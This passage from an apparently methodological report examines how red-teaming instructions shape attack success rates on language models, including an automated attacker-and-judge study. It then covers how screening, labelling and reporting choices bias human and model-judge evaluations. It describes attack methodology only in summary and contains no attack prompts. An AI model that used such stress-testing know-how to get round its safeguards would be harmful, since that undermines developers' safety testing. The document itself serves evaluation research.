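The *STAR* instructions called for attacks on social groups, and many of the conversations were about gender and race. Red-teamers in the other two exercises had more freedom, but their attacks also clustered around particular subjects. Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than detailed ones. The comparison can't isolate the effect of instructions, because the exercises also used different people and models.

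A red team also should not necessarily copy the pattern in the last column, because a user might flag a useless restaurant recommendation, which matters less than help with a crime. Still, 30% of the conversations users flagged involved advice and recommendations, a subject the three red-teaming exercises barely covered.

Detailed assignments can reveal patterns that a looser exercise would miss. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between races, or between genders, in how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes about them. But because they had spread the attacks across combinations of race and gender, they could see that the model was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men. If red-teamers had chosen their own targets, there might have been too few attacks on each combination to detect this difference.

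The drawback of tightly specified assignments is that red-teamers have more to keep in mind. Weidinger and colleagues warn that such assignments may make it harder for experts to use their knowledge, and suggest giving them to experts as starting points.

### A controlled test of instructions

The most detailed evidence on instructions comes from Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some defined each type of harm in detail, while others never explained what counted as harmful.

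They then tested the effect of changing the instructions while keeping the attacker the same.

1. They took the instructions from five real exercises for human red-teamers, including Anthropic's from 2022.
2. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. The broadest version named only the kind of harm, and the most detailed named one specific example. This produced 45 instruction sets.
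3. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each set, refined them automatically and tried them on five target models.
4. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 6 or more as successful attacks.

This gave 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced valid results.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
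| Explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Level of detail about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Suppose a developer tests a model using instructions without examples, then retests it unchanged a year later with examples added. If these figures applied, successful attacks would rise from 144 to 217 per 1,000, and the developer might conclude that the model had become less safe. Adding definitions instead could make the same model look safer.

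Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal. The success rates alone can't confirm this explanation.

The results for examples and definitions are observational. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but whether a set had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original exercises it came from. The averages imply that about two of the five had examples and about two had definitions. The comparison between 21.7% and 14.4% therefore covers thousands of attacks but only five original exercises, which also differed in other ways. If the exercises with examples were also better written, the effect of the better writing would look like an effect of the examples.

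The researchers had more control over how detailed the instructions were, but the effect of detail depended on the type of harm. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded 20.7% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% with the most specific. For loss of autonomy, the rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the most specific. On one well-guarded target, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with more detailed ones.

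A higher success rate doesn't always mean the instructions are better. Broad instructions may let an attacker collect many mild failures, while specific ones direct the attacker toward the severe harm that most worries the developer. The study counted any reply above the cutoff as one success, however serious the harm.

Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the kind of harm and the target model affect the success rate. The overall rate was about 17%. A typical change in the kind of harm would raise it to about 20%, and a typical change of model would raise it to about 21%. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. But models may have better safeguards against some harms than others, in which case the difference between harms reflects those safeguards as well as the wording of the instructions. The estimates are also rough, because they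 come from only three kinds of harm and five models.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the attackers were simulated by language models, which can respond strongly to small changes in wording that a person might ignore. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the tests with a more advanced proprietary model, first as attacker and then as target. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to one weak attacker, but it doesn't show how people would respond.

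The earlier study of crowdworkers who wrote test questions found that people copy examples, so examples could plausibly influence human red-teamers too. They might also make the attacks less varied. The success rates don't count distinct flaws, so a developer could learn less from 217 successes against one weakness than from 144 spread over ten.

### When a red team finds little

A red team's report of no failures in some area means little unless the team had a fair chance of finding them. In the invented example, suppose the chance that the model has the flaw is 50% before testing. The table shows how likely the flaw still is after each team finds nothing.

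| Team | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance the flaw exists after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people without the background | 0% | 50% |
| Two people with the background, but instructions that halve their chances | 44% | 36% |
| Ten people drawn at random | 65% | 26% |
| Two people with the background and suitable instructions | 75% | 20% |

The first team has told the developer nothing about this flaw, however many hours it spent on the test. Similarly, because Anthropic's crowd made no attacks involving code, the lack of code-related failures in its data is no evidence that the models handled code safely. Feffer and colleagues argue that if an exercise finds few harms of a certain kind, that may be due to its instructions as well as to the model.

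A long list of failures can also mislead. *STAR* has many conversations about bias because its instructions sent people to look for it, so their number doesn't show that the model handled bias worse than account security. Dividing the number of successful attacks in each area by the number of attempts gives a fairer comparison, but it doesn't account for differences in the attackers' skill or in how readily the raters call something a failure.

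## How can selection be designed and reported so that its effects can be checked?

A developer can make the effects of selection easier to check by screening raters for how carefully they work instead of for their opinions, paying some unscreened people to judge the same items, keeping each person's labels, and publishing how it chose everyone. None of these steps is technically difficult, but most cost money, and some lower the rater agreement that reviewers like to see. Researchers have done much more thorough tests of ways to use individual labels than of ways to choose people.

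### Screening for care

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig et al.) suggests checking whether raters agree with themselves, rather than removing those who disagree with others. A developer can show candidates some items twice, with enough work in between that they are unlikely to remember their first answers. In the two-view example, A-raters and B-raters give opposite labels on contested items, but both would repeat their own labels about 88% of the time if their slips were independent. People guessing between two labels would repeat their first label 50% of the time. If candidates must repeat their label on at least 15 of 20 items to pass, about 97% of careful raters on either side would pass, along with about 2% of guessers.

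Someone who marks everything "safe" would get a perfect score on this test, so the developer also needs a few control items with obvious answers. If half of the control items are obviously unsafe, the person who always answers "safe" scores only 50% on them. Fleisig and colleagues cite a project by de Marneffe and others, who used items on which they assumed nobody could reasonably disagree.

The repeats add 20 labels per candidate and some delay. Control items can also help identify some of the candidates who misread the rubric the same way both times.

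Fleisig and colleagues also recommend several rounds of qualification tasks, citing the search for dependable raters on Mechanical Turk described earlier. But the researchers who ran that search checked candidates' answers against their own ratings. Extra rounds protect people with unusual opinions only if the rounds test something other than opinion.

### Reference labels from two organisations

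A developer that still wants to test judgement can ask a second organisation, such as a patients' group, to label the test items independently, and then score candidates only on items where the two sets of labels match. Suppose the developer holds view A, the other organisation holds view B, and both make accidental errors as often as raters do. Contested items would fall from 30% of the scored test to about 8%, and A-raters and B-raters would both have an expected score of about 91%.

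Having a second organisation approve the reference labels works only if that organisation might disagree with the developer. One that shares the developer's view would approve nearly the same labels and make them seem more independent than they are.

Indirect evidence suggests that the choice of labeller matters more for finer distinctions. In one of the sexism datasets that Pandya and colleagues studied, expert labels matched the majority vote 97% of the time on whether a post was sexist, but only 84% of the time on which of 11 kinds of sexism it contained. On a 100-item test of the finer question, the correct answer to about 16 items would depend on whether the developer used the expert labels or the majority vote.

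Dropping disputed items makes the test easier and less informative about how candidates handle hard cases. The developer can instead keep those items unscored and use the answers to see how candidates' opinions divide before anyone is rejected.

### An unscreened comparison panel

The most direct way to find out what a screening test does is to hire some raters who haven't passed it. OpenAI's held-out raters for InstructGPT served partly as such a check, but the published account doesn't establish that they judged the same items as the screened raters. A better design gives the same items and instructions to the admitted raters and to a random sample of all applicants, including those who failed.

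The panel can be fairly small if the excluded view is common. In the two-view example, where 40% of candidates are B-raters, a random panel of 20 would include at least three of them more than 99% of the time. If only 5% of candidates held the excluded view, 36% of such panels would include nobody who held it. At one minute per item and $15 an hour, having 20 people judge 100 items each would cost $500.

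Some members of the panel will be careless. The developer can identify them with repeated items and control items, then publish the results with and without them. If the remaining members still differ from the admitted raters on contested items, the screening test has probably excluded people with a particular point of view. The panel includes only people who applied, so it can't be used to check the recruitment channel.

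### Sampling by group

Fleisig and colleagues recommend a representative sample when the aim is to learn what a population thinks. A developer can also divide the pool by characteristics likely to cause disagreement, such as the countries where people will use the model, and recruit extra raters from groups that would otherwise be small. Demographics often predict individual ratings poorly, so relevant experience or attitudes may be a better basis for the groups.

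The developer then has to correct for the extra recruitment. Suppose 90% of users live in country X and 10% in country Y, and the developer hires 50 raters from each. If 40% of the raters from X and 70% of those from Y call a reply harmful, the simple average is 55%. Weighting each country by its share of users gives an estimate for all users of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70%, or 43%.

Recruiting 100 raters in proportion to the users would give a more precise overall estimate, but only ten raters would come from Y. Recruiting equal numbers from each group gives up some of that precision to learn more about the smaller group.

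Fleisig and colleagues also point out that repeatedly asking people from minority groups for their opinions can burden them, especially if the resulting product serves them no better. They add that detailed records of raters' backgrounds put the raters' privacy at risk.

### Keeping individual labels

Developers often combine several raters' labels into one and discard the originals. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, explain how this can make a model's training data contradictory. If two posts contain the same insult but different raters judge them, a majority vote may label one hateful and the other acceptable, even though every rater was consistent.

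Their alternative uses one shared language model to process each post and a separate output layer for each rater to predict that rater's label. The model trains only on labels that people actually gave. It then predicts how every rater would have labeled each post, and the researchers take the majority of those predictions.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech. The new model had an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100 for predicting the majority label, against 57.3 for an ordinary model trained only on majority labels. Its advantage came from fewer false alarms. Of the posts it flagged, 59% were hateful by majority vote, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. But it found only 60% of the hateful posts, while the ordinary model found 69%. A moderation team that worries most about missing hate speech might prefer the ordinary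 model.

The separate predictions also give a measure of uncertainty, which is the share of raters predicted to say "hateful" multiplied by the share predicted to say "not hateful". It ranges from 0, when all the predictions match, to 0.25, when they split evenly. It averaged 0.05 when the model's majority prediction was correct and 0.17 when it was wrong. A developer could use it to send divisive posts to a human moderator.

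Results were mixed on a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts. The new model beat the ordinary one on two of six emotions, and on four of six when the researchers kept only the 53 raters who had each labelled more than 1,000 posts. The two models' scores largely overlapped in both comparisons. Keeping individual labels therefore seems to lose little accuracy, though there is limited evidence that it improves accuracy. It also adds little training time. On the Gab data, one training run took 22.3 minutes instead of 20.5.

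The method needs many labels per rater, and the average person in the Gab project labelled about 4,800 posts. This conflicts with another recommendation from Fleisig and colleagues, to cap how much one person can label so that a few people don't dominate the dataset. A developer may have to choose between modelling a few people well and collecting labels from many.

Even a developer that doesn't want to model individual raters has a reason to save each rater's labels. If two raters call a reply safe and one calls it unsafe, the majority label is "safe". A team that later decides to investigate every reply that any rater called unsafe needs the original labels. The main risk is to privacy, since thousands of labels from one person can reveal their politics or identity. Giving each rater a different random identifier in every project reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

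### Choosing whose judgement counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also predicts individual raters' labels, but it asks the developer to choose explicitly which people should decide.

1. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment.
2. The developer fills the seats of a jury by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men.
3. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them.
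4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed 12-person juries for an imaginary platform, and the researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. On average, 74% of the dataset's original raters were White. About three quarters of the members of the moderators' juries were non-White, 2.9 times the share among the original raters.

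The juries' decisions on whether a comment was toxic differed from a standard classifier's in about 14% of cases. These comments were more divisive, with two random raters disagreeing about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others. The average error in predicting the chosen jurors' own ratings fell from 1.05 points to 0.62.

This is good evidence that the jury system represents the chosen people better than a standard classifier does. It doesn't show that the new decisions were better, and the moderators' choice of jurors may not explain the whole 14%. The jury system also used a different model, which predicted average ratings more accurately even when the mix of raters stayed the same. Running the jury system with the dataset's original mix of raters would separate the effect of the model from the effect of choosing jurors.

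Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude people who matter or, deliberately or not, choose racist jurors. On average, the researchers also had to drop about 4% of the requested juror places because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of characteristics. Where a group has only a few members in the dataset, their predicted opinions stand for everyone like them. A jury also can't include anyone who failed the original screening test, so if that test removed every B-rater, the developer has none to choose.

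Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people affected by its decisions can object. They compare this to US courts, where the parties can challenge the removal of jurors on forbidden grounds.

### The case for a single standard

Using several standards makes results harder to compare and act on. A moderation system has to remove a comment or leave it up, even when its jurors disagree. If every developer designs its own jury, a score of 80% at one company may mean something different from 80% at another. A developer could also try ten juries and publish only the results from the one that made its model look best.

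Fleisig and colleagues accept part of this objection. Most systems still produce a single output, and researchers lack good ways to score it against a range of opinions. Even projects that set out to preserve disagreement usually evaluate their models against averaged labels.

But a single standard also depends on whose judgement counts. As in the two-view example, developers with opposite views can report the same agreement figure, so readers could easily compare the figures and still be misled.

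A reasonable compromise is to choose one rule for the main result before collecting the labels, then publish breakdowns alongside that result. This gives managers one figure to act on and makes it harder to choose raters afterwards whose labels give a convenient result. If the individual labels are available, other people can apply a common rule to several companies' results.

The developer can also resolve some disagreements by finding a better answer. Fleisig and colleagues describe one rater who prefers an answer because it isn't discriminatory and another who prefers a different answer because it is concise. A concise answer that isn't discriminatory could satisfy both. When the views are incompatible, the developer has to choose between them and should report which it chose. The objection is correct for prescriptive labelling.

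### How many raters are needed

Even a well-chosen panel gives unreliable results if it is too small. The usual way to calculate this comes from generalizability theory, which divides the error in a score among its sources. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017), a study of a test for teachers, uses the theory to estimate how the error would change with more items or more raters. When every rater judges every item, the variance of the mean score is

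variance = (item variance ÷ I) + (rater variance ÷ R) + (residual variance ÷ (I × R))

Here *I* is the number of items and *R* is the number of raters. Item variance comes from some items getting higher scores than others, and rater variance from some raters scoring more generously. The residual covers everything else, including one rater's unusual reaction to one item. The square root of the result is the standard error, and the true mean usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

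Suppose the three variances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. With three raters and 170 items, the calculation is

0.5 ÷ 170 + 0.2 ÷ 3 + 0.8 ÷ 510 = 0.0029 + 0.0667 + 0.0016 = 0.0712

The standard error is 0.27, and differences between raters cause 94% of the variance. The table shows what happens with other combinations.

| Raters | Items | Total judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170 | 510 | 0.27 |
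| 3 | 340 | 1,020 | 0.26 |
| 14 | 36 | 504 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 17 | 510 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 170 | 5,100 | 0.10 |

Doubling the number of items barely helps, because the same three people judge all of them. Spreading about the same number of judgements over 14 raters reduces the error by roughly a third at almost no extra labelling cost, though the developer has to recruit and train more people.

The formula assumes that the raters are a fair sample of the people the developer wants to learn about. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explicitly treats its raters as representative of a larger population of possible raters. Selection can make this assumption false. If a screening test admits only similar people and cuts the rater variance from 0.2 to 0.05, the standard error for three raters and 170 items falls from 0.27 to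 0.15. The result looks more precise, even if the mean rating has moved further from that of the whole pool.

Comparing two models can be easier than estimating one model's score, because a rater who is harsh on both doesn't affect the difference between them. But raters may still differ in how much they prefer one model. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using simulations based on DICES, in which every rater judged every conversation. They compared a good simulated model with one they had made worse by randomly changing 30% of its ratings.

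One set of simulations used the same raters for every conversation, while another drew new raters for each conversation, which ignores that people carry their habits from one item to the next. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for one measure of accuracy was 0.045 in the first, realistic set and 0.019 in the second. An analyst who ignores raters' habits will therefore tend to be too confident in the results. Accounting for those habits is possible only if the dataset keeps an identifier for each rater.

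The number of raters needed varies with the task and the measure.

- *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, with 1,000 items, simulated comparisons needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance on a measure of average error. On another measure, which counts the items each model wins, more items helped more than extra raters did.
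- In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, rankings became stable with 100 to 200 raters, depending on the number of systems. Small differences between scores remained uncertain even then.
- In a set of toxicity ratings that Pandita and colleagues also used, one rating per item was often the best way to divide a fixed budget.

A developer can replace these rough guides with a pilot study. If ten people judge the same 30 items, the developer can estimate the three variances and use them to choose the numbers.

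### What published papers report

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 computational linguistics papers in which people evaluated longer pieces of machine-written text. The median number of raters was three, and the median number of items was 170. Each median was calculated separately from the papers that gave that figure, so the two together don't describe a typical study. In many studies, the raters may also have divided the items among themselves. Still, of the papers that gave the number of raters, 32% had used three and another 20% had used two.

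None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates how large a study must be to detect a given difference. Only 22% described steps to ensure the quality of the labels, and 65% did not mention recruitment platforms, though some of their raters may have been students or colleagues recruited directly. Not all of the quality steps were reassuring, since one was to keep only items on which every rater agreed, which guarantees high agreement.

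Mei and colleagues checked each paper for 20 pieces of information, and the median paper included seven. They gave credit for any mention of a topic, however brief.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues, whose 2026 audit used a language model to read 1,603 papers, calculate a reporting score for each of the 2,667 labelling tasks they found:

score = relevant details reported ÷ relevant details

The relevant details depend on the task. For example, a project with one rater doesn't lose marks for omitting inter-rater agreement, while a project on hate speech is also expected to describe its raters' backgrounds. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found information about recruitment for 90% of tasks and about expertise for 87%, but published guidelines for only 34%, raters' language proficiency for 24% and descriptions of training for 19%.

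The 90% for recruitment is compatible with Mei and colleagues' finding that 65% of papers did not report the platform, because a paper that reports using crowdworkers has described its recruitment strategy even if it never names the platform. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also searched for papers that mentioned human labelling in the title or abstract, and they warn that this may make their reporting rates higher than those of the field as a whole.

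A paper can score high and still leave readers unable to check its selection. If 15 details are relevant and a paper leaves out only its screening test, it scores 93%, but readers can't tell whether the test removed people who disagreed. The score also measures only whether researchers described a procedure, not how good it was.

Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that used them to build datasets. Reporting scores rose between 2018 and 2021, then rose more slowly after the field's main conferences introduced a checklist for responsible research in 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist brought a large immediate improvement. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely verify the answers.

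Better reporting would take little space. Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of their own project into one paragraph. Commercial developers disclose even less about their raters, and unwillingness is a more likely reason than lack of space.

### Model judges inherit the selection

Researchers increasingly collect human ratings to check whether a model judge can be trusted. At one large conference, the share of papers in which people and model judges rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025, according to Mei and colleagues. If the raters in such a check were selected for their opinions, the judge that matches them best will tend to produce ratings that reflect those opinions.

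Suppose a developer compares two judges. Both label every plain item correctly, but on contested items one always follows view A and the other view B. The table shows how often each judge would match the labels of the screened raters, who all hold view A, and the labels of the original candidate pool.

| | Match with screened raters | Match with original pool |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that follows view A | 93.5% | 83.9% |
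| Judge that follows view B | 69.5% | 79.1% |

The view-A judge looks like the obvious choice when measured against the screened raters, where it leads by 24 points, but its lead is about five points when measured against the original pool. A developer that rewrites a judge's prompt until the judge matches the screened raters would push it towards view A in the same way.

The judge may then apply view A more strictly than the people did. Screening raised the share of labels on contested items that follow view A from 58% to 90%, and a judge that makes no mistakes in applying it raises the share to 100%. The developer may use that judge on millions of replies that no person will read.

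Rerunning the judge doesn't help, because it will give the same kind of answer. Using several models can reveal some of the variation. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) treats the choice of model, the prompt template and the format as separate sources of variation, much as the formula above treats items and raters. But if the developer chose all the models because they matched the same screened raters, the models' agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right.

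Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked their model against labels they had agreed among themselves, so it inherited their reading of the papers. This matters little for factual questions, such as whether a paper states what raters earned, but more for vaguer categories such as expertise. For contested items, a developer should validate the model judge against an unscreened panel and publish the results for each group separately.

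### What to report

A developer or researcher could publish the following in a page or two, with the labels in a separate file.

- **The selection rubric:** every criterion and cutoff, who wrote them, and who supplied the reference labels.
- **The numbers:** how many people applied, passed, failed and left, and how many the developer removed later and why.
- **Recruitment:** where the raters came from, what they earned, and any background information relevant to the task.
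- **The task:** the full instructions, and whether raters were to apply a standard or give their own judgement.
- **The workload:** the number of raters and items, and how many labels each person supplied.
- **The labels:** each rater's individual labels under a random identifier, or the reason for withholding them.
- **Agreement:** the figures before and after any filtering, with contested items shown separately.
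- **The comparison panel:** how unscreened people judged the same items.
- **Model judges:** which raters the developer used to validate the judge, and how those people were selected.
- **Red-teaming:** how the developer chose the team, what instructions it gave, and how many attempts the team made in each area, including areas where it found nothing.
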